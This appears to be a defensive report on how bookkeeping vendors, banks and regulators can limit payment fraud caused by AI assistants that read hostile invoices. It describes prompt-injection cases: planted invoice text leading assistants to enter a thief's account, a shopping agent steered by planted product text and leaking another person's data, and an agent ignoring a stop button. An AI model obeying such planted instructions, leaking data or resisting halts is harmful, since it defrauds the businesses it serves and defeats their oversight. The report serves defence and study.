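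Ordinary code should fill in this screen with the exact values the software will use, because a summary written by the model could repeat an outsider's false account of the payment. The screen also has to be complete, unlike the first approval request in Claude for Excel.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Meta says that users may blindly confirm a warning. Neither measured how often this happens, so a vendor can't assume that an approval step stops any particular share of false payments.

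The number of approval requests probably matters. Suppose a firm pays 200 bills a month and an employee spends 30 seconds approving each one. That takes 20 hours a year, and nearly all of the 2,400 requests are harmless. If the software asked only about the 3 percent of payments that go to a new or changed account, there would be 72 requests a year, and the employee could spend five minutes on each in a total of six hours. But no one would check the other 2,328 payments, where the software might have entered a false amount or paid a bill for timber that never arrived. The firm could regain some of that protection if the software also asked about unusually large bills.

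Even five minutes may not be enough if the employee looks only at the assistant's screen. The screen can show that the timber supplier's account number has changed and that the new one came from the invoice. To find out whether the account belongs to the supplier, the employee needs another source, such as the bank or a phone call to the supplier.

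## Checking payments and detecting attacks across customers

Suppose the joinery firm receives a $4,200 timber invoice with a thief's account number on it. The assistant copies the number onto a bill, and a busy employee approves it. Checks on the payment itself can still save the firm's money. They work the same way whether the wrong number came from a planted instruction, a false invoice or a typing error. The firm and the banks can check each payment, and the vendor can also look for the same false account at many firms.

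### Calling the supplier

The *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) from OSMP, France's observatory for payment security, advises payers who have doubts about a payee to call back, especially after a recent change of bank details. Forensic accountants give similar advice in Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud*. One expert in the guide describes fraudsters who set up phone lines where AI voices pose as a company's staff, so calling the number printed on an invoice doesn't prove that the invoice is genuine. Neither publication gives figures on how many frauds a call prevents.

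If an assistant can edit supplier records, the phone number in a record may be as false as the account number. The firm should therefore take the phone number from a signed contract or an old letter. Alternatively, the vendor could bar the assistant from changing suppliers' contact and bank details.

A second approver helps most when they have different information from the first, because two people looking at the same screen may well miss the same false account. A thief has more to get past if one of them calls the supplier and the other won't release the payment without a note of the call. Nacha, which writes the rules for the main American bank transfer network (ACH), suggests that businesses control changes to their suppliers' payment details. QuickBooks' approval workflows don't cover those changes, so a firm that wants this control has to set it up separately.

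### Delays and limits for new accounts

Delaying the first payment to a new account gives someone time to notice a mistake, and limiting its size reduces the loss. In the earlier invented example, 270 of 100,000 customers each lost $4,200, about $1.13 million in all. If the vendor released only $500 to a new account at first and held the rest for three days, the thief would get at most $135,000 if someone discovered the fraud within the three days. Honest new suppliers would also have to wait for most of their money.

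Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the British payments regulator, describes a payment firm that began to hold riskier payments and also introduced better detection models, clearer warnings and closer monitoring of incoming money. The firm's losses were around 50 percent below its own forecast, but because it made these changes together, nobody can tell how much the holds contributed.

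Since October 2024, British law has allowed banks to hold suspicious payments for up to 72 extra hours. EU negotiators agreed in late 2025 on a payments law that would make payment firms offer spending limits and ways to block payments, according to Linklaters' *Payments in 2026* (2026). OSMP still described it as a future law in September 2026.

Prevention is worth some inconvenience because recovery often fails. Frontier Economics found that British sending firms recovered 16 percent of the value of reimbursable claims. The FBI team's higher rate, 58 percent, covers only the cases it took on.

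### How a payee check works

Most payee checks compare a name with an account number. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains the EU version, which payment firms must offer for ordinary and instant transfers in euros. The payer enters a name and an account number, and the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they match. The result can be a match, a close match, no match, or check not possible. For a close match, the payer sees the name on the account. The payer can still make the transfer after a warning.

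Britain's version, Confirmation of Payee, covers more than 99 percent of transactions on the country's two main bank transfer systems, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Anti-fraud tool Confirmation of Payee expanded to hundreds of more firms*.

A bookkeeping assistant weakens the check if it takes both the name and the account number from the invoice, because the bank then tests only whether two details supplied by an outsider match each other. The name should therefore come from the firm's stored record of the supplier. The bank's answer should go to a person or to ordinary program code that stops the payment if they don't match, because an assistant already misled by an invoice might ignore a warning.

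EU law also lets businesses opt out of the check when they submit many payments together, such as a month's bills. A firm that opts out to save time also loses the check on the false bill. According to OSMP, the check may also be unavailable for some payments, such as international transfers and transfers in foreign currencies.

Even a match shows only that the account belongs to the named party, not that the firm owes that party anything.

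### Evidence that payee checks reduce fraud

The recent British evaluation by Frontier Economics can't show the effect of payee checks because its comparison starts in 2023. The largest banking groups introduced these checks, called Confirmation of Payee, from 2020, when they already covered about 90 percent of transactions. The evaluation found that the value of scams in which victims authorised the payment was about 21 percent lower after October 2024 than in 2023. It attributes at least part of that fall to the rule that banks must reimburse victims, partly because fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. The only businesses it covers are the very small ones that this rule protects.

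Italian figures are more suggestive. The Bank of Italy's *Rapporto sulle operazioni di pagamento fraudolente in Italia* (Ardizzi, Figoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fraud rate on instant transfers, by value, fell 38 percent from the first half of 2025 to the second. It presumes that banks' preventive measures, including the payee check, contributed. But the check was compulsory for less than three months of the second half. The fraud rate on ordinary transfers, to which the check also applies, barely changed, although it was already much lower. Fraud that relied on deceiving the payer, which a payee check should help to prevent, also grew from 58 to 72 percent of the value of fraudulent transfers.

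The most direct evidence comes from Australia, where the check started in July 2025. Australian Payments Plus' *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026) reports that customers of one bank abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a "no match" result. More than 10,000 of these were going to accounts listed on an exchange where banks share information about financial crime. The check therefore probably stopped thousands of frauds at that bank, though the figures come from the company that runs the service.

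Only about one in 45 of the abandoned payments was going to a listed account. Some of the others may also have been fraudulent, but many were probably innocent payments with a misspelt name or a wrong digit. French figures also suggest that many failed checks are innocent. Natixis' *Verification of Payee* reports that 80 percent of 180 million checks in the first month at a service used by most French banks gave a match or a partial match, so about 36 million gave neither.

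By a rough calculation, very few of those warnings could have concerned fraud. In Italy, about four transfers in 100,000 are fraudulent. If the French share of mismatches applied there, 20,000 of those 100,000 transfers would lack a match. Even if all four frauds were among them, only one warning in 5,000 would concern fraud. Warnings about first payments to a new account are probably more likely to concern fraud, but a firm that sees many harmless mismatches may still learn to ignore them.

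Some payers ignore Confirmation of Payee warnings. In a survey of just over 2,000 people for Lloyds Bank, reported around 2022 in Finextra's *Millions of Brits risking fraud by ignoring Confirmation of Payee warnings*, 8 percent admitted paying without further checks after a mismatch. Fewer than half said they would check further when the service was unavailable.

### The American monitoring rules

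Since 2026, Nacha's rules have required the parties to an ACH payment to look for fraud, but they do not require a name check. The first phase began on 20 March and covered all banks that send payments and the largest businesses and processors. The volume thresholds ended on 19 June (ePayResources, *Payments Industry News*, 2026), so even a small joinery firm that pays its suppliers by ACH now needs procedures "reasonably intended to identify" fraudulent payments, and must review them every year.

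The rules also cover companies that perform any part of ACH processing for a paying business. A bookkeeping vendor that sends customers' payments over the network would probably fall under them, but one that only drafts bills would not. Nacha suggests that such processors look at the number, speed and size of the payments they send. The rules cover payments that someone induced by misrepresenting their identity, authority or the ownership of an account, including through business email compromise.

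However, Nacha's rules do not require monitoring before a payment goes through, even though Nacha acknowledges that this gives the best chance of preventing fraud. The rules also leave liability unchanged, so a firm that loses money can't use them to shift the loss to its bank.

Receiving banks may make more difference. Nacha (2026) described March as the first time they had a role in this monitoring. A receiving bank can see when a new or long-unused account suddenly receives a series of similar payments, even if the payers use different banks and bookkeeping tools. It can then delay access to the money or return it. But it sees the pattern only once payments start to arrive, while a bookkeeping vendor could see it when the account first appears on draft bills.

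### Signed payment mandates

When a software agent buys something, the seller or bank needs evidence that a person agreed to the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this evidence through signed mandates. An intent mandate records what the user wants, a cart mandate lists the goods and the price, and a payment mandate authorises the payment. Each mandate has a digital signature, a code that the signer's software uses a secret key to calculate from the mandate's contents. Changing even one digit of the contents makes the signature invalid.

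A similar mandate could protect the timber payment after approval. If an employee signed a payment of $4,200 to one account and faulty or malicious software then replaced the account number, the bank could detect the change and refuse to pay. But the signature would not protect against an account number that was already false when the employee signed.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this weakness in *Whispers of Wealth*, using a shopping agent they built on AP2 and an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a seller's product description contained planted instructions, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six the choice clearly contradicted the user's wishes. Without the planted text, no irrelevant product came first. All the resulting mandates still had valid signatures, because nobody had altered them after signing.

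In another ten trials, a user tried to get the agent to disclose someone else's data. The agent disclosed it in two trials and made a partial attempt in three more. In one failure, the agent accepted the user's claimed identity without verifying it, much as Meta's recovery tool accepted a stranger's email address.

The experiment was small, and ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent. Debi and colleagues measured how the agent ranked products, not how many people would have bought the wrong shoes, and in AP2 a user reviews the cart before paying. Still, the central finding follows from how signatures work, because a signature proves what someone approved but not that they had accurate information.

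A valid signature could even hurt a defrauded business, because it would help the bank argue that the firm had authorised the payment. A mandate would protect the firm better if the employee signed an instruction such as "pay the timber supplier no more than $5,000, to the account already on file". Ordinary code could then reject a payment to any other account, whatever the assistant had read.

### Patterns that only the vendor can see

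The accountants interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy recommend checking a firm's supplier list for two suppliers that share a bank account. The joinery firm may never find such a pair, because a thief usually needs to put their bank account under only one supplier. But a vendor with 100,000 customers could notice within minutes that a bank account it had never seen before had appeared in the books of dozens of them.

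Similar documents followed by similar unusual actions are another warning sign. Suppose 40 firms receive nearly identical invoices, and at 30 of them the assistant then tries to edit a supplier's bank details, which it rarely does. No single firm would see anything remarkable, but the vendor could spot the pattern across firms, even if the invoices named different receiving accounts, as the false ServiceNow invoices did in August.

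When a supplier uses QuickBooks itself, its books may already contain its real bank account details. Intuit could also compare those with the details on a bill sent in the supplier's name. Suppliers would have to agree to this use of their data.

Most of the checks that Intuit and Sage have described publicly work within one firm's books, such as approval rules, audit logs and warnings about duplicates or uncertain supplier matches. The two companies may also compare accounts across customers without announcing it, since publishing the details would help fraudsters. But customers can't judge a protection they don't know about, and should not assume it exists.

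### From alert to halt

Speed matters more than the exact threshold for an alert, as an invented example shows. A thief sends a false invoice to 100,000 customer firms at an even pace over 50 hours. As in the earlier example, the assistant obeys the invoice at 9 percent of the firms, here by entering the thief's account in their books. Of all the firms, 0.27 percent lose $4,200 each. In an average hour, 2,000 firms receive the invoice, the assistant enters the account at 180 of them, and 5.4 lose a total of $22,680.

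The vendor's system raises an alert when the same new account appears at three customers, which takes about a minute. If the vendor then needs *d* hours to halt the payments, the customers lose about $22,680 × *d*. The last column of the table is for a vendor that also holds every payment to a new account for 24 hours, so a halt can still stop waiting payments.

| Time from alert to halt | Firms that lose money | Loss without a hold | Loss with a 24-hour hold |
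|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | About 5 | $23,000 | None |
| 8 hours | About 43 | $181,000 | None |
| 24 hours | About 130 | $544,000 | Almost none |
| 36 hours | About 194 | $816,000 | $272,000 |
| No halt | 270 | $1,134,000 | $1,134,000 |

If the vendor waited until the receiving account appeared at 30 customers instead of three, the alert would come nine minutes later and customers would lose about $3,400 more. That may be worthwhile if it prevents many false alarms. Customers would lose far more if the alert arrived on a Friday evening when the office was empty. But if the thief divided the payments among many receiving accounts, a high threshold would delay the alert longer.

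The hold gives people time to investigate. Without it, the vendor would need to act almost immediately. A thief would have to reach 2,800 customers to break even, and could do so in under 90 minutes with a fully reliable exploit. Ramp took 23 days to acknowledge a researcher's report, which suggests that vendors can't count on reacting quickly unless they have prepared.

### False alarms and blocked payments

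The same new account can appear at many customers for an innocent reason. If the timber supplier changes banks, all its customers receive the new details at about the same time. An account that appears under several suppliers' names looks more suspicious, but it may belong to a finance company that has bought those suppliers' unpaid invoices and now collects the money.

Suppose 5,000 suppliers change banks in a year, and each has at least three customers using the tool. The vendor would get about 20 false alerts per working day, which would take staff ten hours a day to investigate at half an hour each. A payee check could clear many of them automatically, leaving staff to investigate mainly the accounts whose names do not match.

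The vendor also has to decide how much to stop. If all 100,000 customers paid 200 bills a month, with 3 percent going to new or changed accounts, the number of bills disrupted would vary widely between the options.

| What the vendor stops | Effect on honest customers in one day | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the suspicious account | Almost none | The thief may have other accounts |
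| Payments to all new or changed accounts | 20,000 late payments | The assistant may still leak data |
| The assistant's invoice reader | Staff enter about 667,000 bills by hand | False bills may already be in the books |
| All payments | About 667,000 late payments | The assistant may still leak data |

The vendor can reasonably block payments to a single suspicious account immediately, even on weak evidence, because a mistake harms only one supplier. It needs stronger evidence to stop payments to all new accounts. Stopping every payment requires the strongest evidence, because employees could go unpaid if payroll runs through the same system. If the vendor decides on these steps in advance, it will spend less time arguing about them during an attack.

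British banks' experience suggests that targeted checks need not disrupt most payments. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had caused some delays and interruptions, mainly for riskier payments, but saw no clear evidence that people were using fast bank transfers less. It estimated that preventing fraud and handling claims under the reimbursement policies cost payment firms £44–56 million a year.

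### Privacy and shared lists

Comparing accounts across customers means relaxing the separation that normally protects their data. The vendor can limit this by replacing each account number with a code calculated with a secret key. The detection system can then detect the same code at three firms without access to their invoices or payment amounts. Staff would open the records only after an alert, and could warn other customers without naming the firms affected.

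French banks faced a similar conflict, because bank secrecy had prevented them from sharing details of suspicious accounts. A law of November 2025 changed that, and in May 2026 the Banque de France opened a national file of accounts linked to suspected fraud. OSMP explains that a payment firm reports the account number along with details such as the type of fraud and the method used. The bank that holds the account investigates and gives its opinion, and the reporting firm can withdraw the report if it was wrong. Other firms use the file to assess their own customers' payments.

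A bookkeeping vendor's list would need a similar way to correct mistakes, because hundreds of customers could suddenly stop paying a wrongly listed supplier. There are no published results yet on how well the French file works.

Payment firms in France generally have to take part in the scheme, but the law excludes those that only provide account information and those that only start payments from accounts held elsewhere. A bookkeeping vendor with just one of those licences would therefore be left out, even though it might see a false account before any bank did.

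In Britain, attempts to make payment firms share data have stalled. The firms told Frontier Economics that sharing is valuable only when many take part, and that the cost may outweigh the benefit for smaller firms. Bookkeeping vendors that wanted to warn each other would face the same difficulties and would also be helping their competitors.

### Releasing changes in stages

A vendor can reduce the harm from its own mistakes by releasing a new version to a few customers first. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, even though the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. CrowdStrike then began releasing such updates in stages.

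This works better when the first group is larger. Suppose one customer in 2,000 would notice and report a fault on any given day. If 1,000 customers used the new version for three days, the vendor would have about a 78 percent chance of receiving at least one report. With 100 customers, the chance would be 14 percent.

Staged release works well for a fault like the one in Sage Copilot, which a customer discovered by asking an ordinary question. It helps less with a weakness that appears only when someone plants an instruction, because honest customers may never trigger it. The vendor has to look for such weaknesses itself, for instance by repeating every known attack against each new version. Such a test might have shown Bankrbot's developers that their rewrite had removed an important safeguard. Staging also does not protect customers if an intruder controls the update server, as happened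 at M.E.Doc, because the intruder can send a harmful version to everyone.

If a vendor tested an urgent repair on 1 percent of customers for three days, the other 99 percent would remain exposed. The vendor could avoid this by switching off the vulnerable function for everyone while it tests the repair.

### Halting, repairing and warning

A central halt must work outside the assistant, because software that has started a harmful action may not respond to an ordinary stop button, as PromptArmor found with ChatGPT for Google Sheets. Switching off the assistant doesn't undo what it has already done, so the vendor also has to freeze pending payments, just as Meta had to cancel password links that its tool had already sent. The vendor may also need to cancel the access keys that connect the assistant to customers' banks and mailboxes.

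One repair can then protect every customer, but it won't restore altered records. To find those records, the vendor needs logs that show which assistants read the false invoice, what each one did next and where any changed account number came from. The vendor can then restore the old supplier details and remove the false bills.

The vendor should first warn firms that have already paid, because their banks have the best chance of recovering the money in the first hours. Next are firms with a false bill still in their books, then those that received the invoice but whose assistants ignored it. If the logs are incomplete, the vendor should warn more firms than it thinks necessary, because its first estimate may be too low, as Salesloft's was.

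### Resilience laws and bookkeeping vendors

Financial regulators already worry about many firms depending on a few suppliers, but their rules mostly protect banks and other financial firms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their systems, report major incidents and consider whether they rely too heavily on one technology supplier. Their contracts for important services must also include rights to inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving it.

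DORA also lets European supervisors oversee suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial sector. The first list, from November 2025, contained 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also included SAP, which makes accounting software for large companies, but because of what SAP supplies to financial firms.

Bunq is a bank, so DORA covers the systems behind its assistant. DORA normally doesn't cover a vendor that sells bookkeeping software to joineries and dental practices, but it may if the vendor holds a licence to make payments or to collect customers' bank data. A large vendor could also have duties under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, which covers cloud services.

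Britain's regime for critical third parties, in force since January 2025, has a similar gap. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Designated suppliers must test their resilience and report serious incidents to the financial regulators. A bookkeeping vendor with a million small customers could still not be designated if few financial firms depended on it.

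The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published guidance in 2023 on managing such dependence. In 2024 it warned that reliance on a few AI suppliers could endanger the financial system. Its recommendations are not binding, and they too concern financial institutions.

Data protection law applies more widely. In the EU and Britain, a vendor that handles personal data for its customers must tell them about a breach without undue delay. But this duty may not cover a theft through a false invoice, because the theft may not expose any personal data. The joinery firm also lacks the inspection rights that DORA secures for a bank, unless the vendor's standard contract includes them. After an attack, the firm might never learn whether its assistant had read the false invoice.
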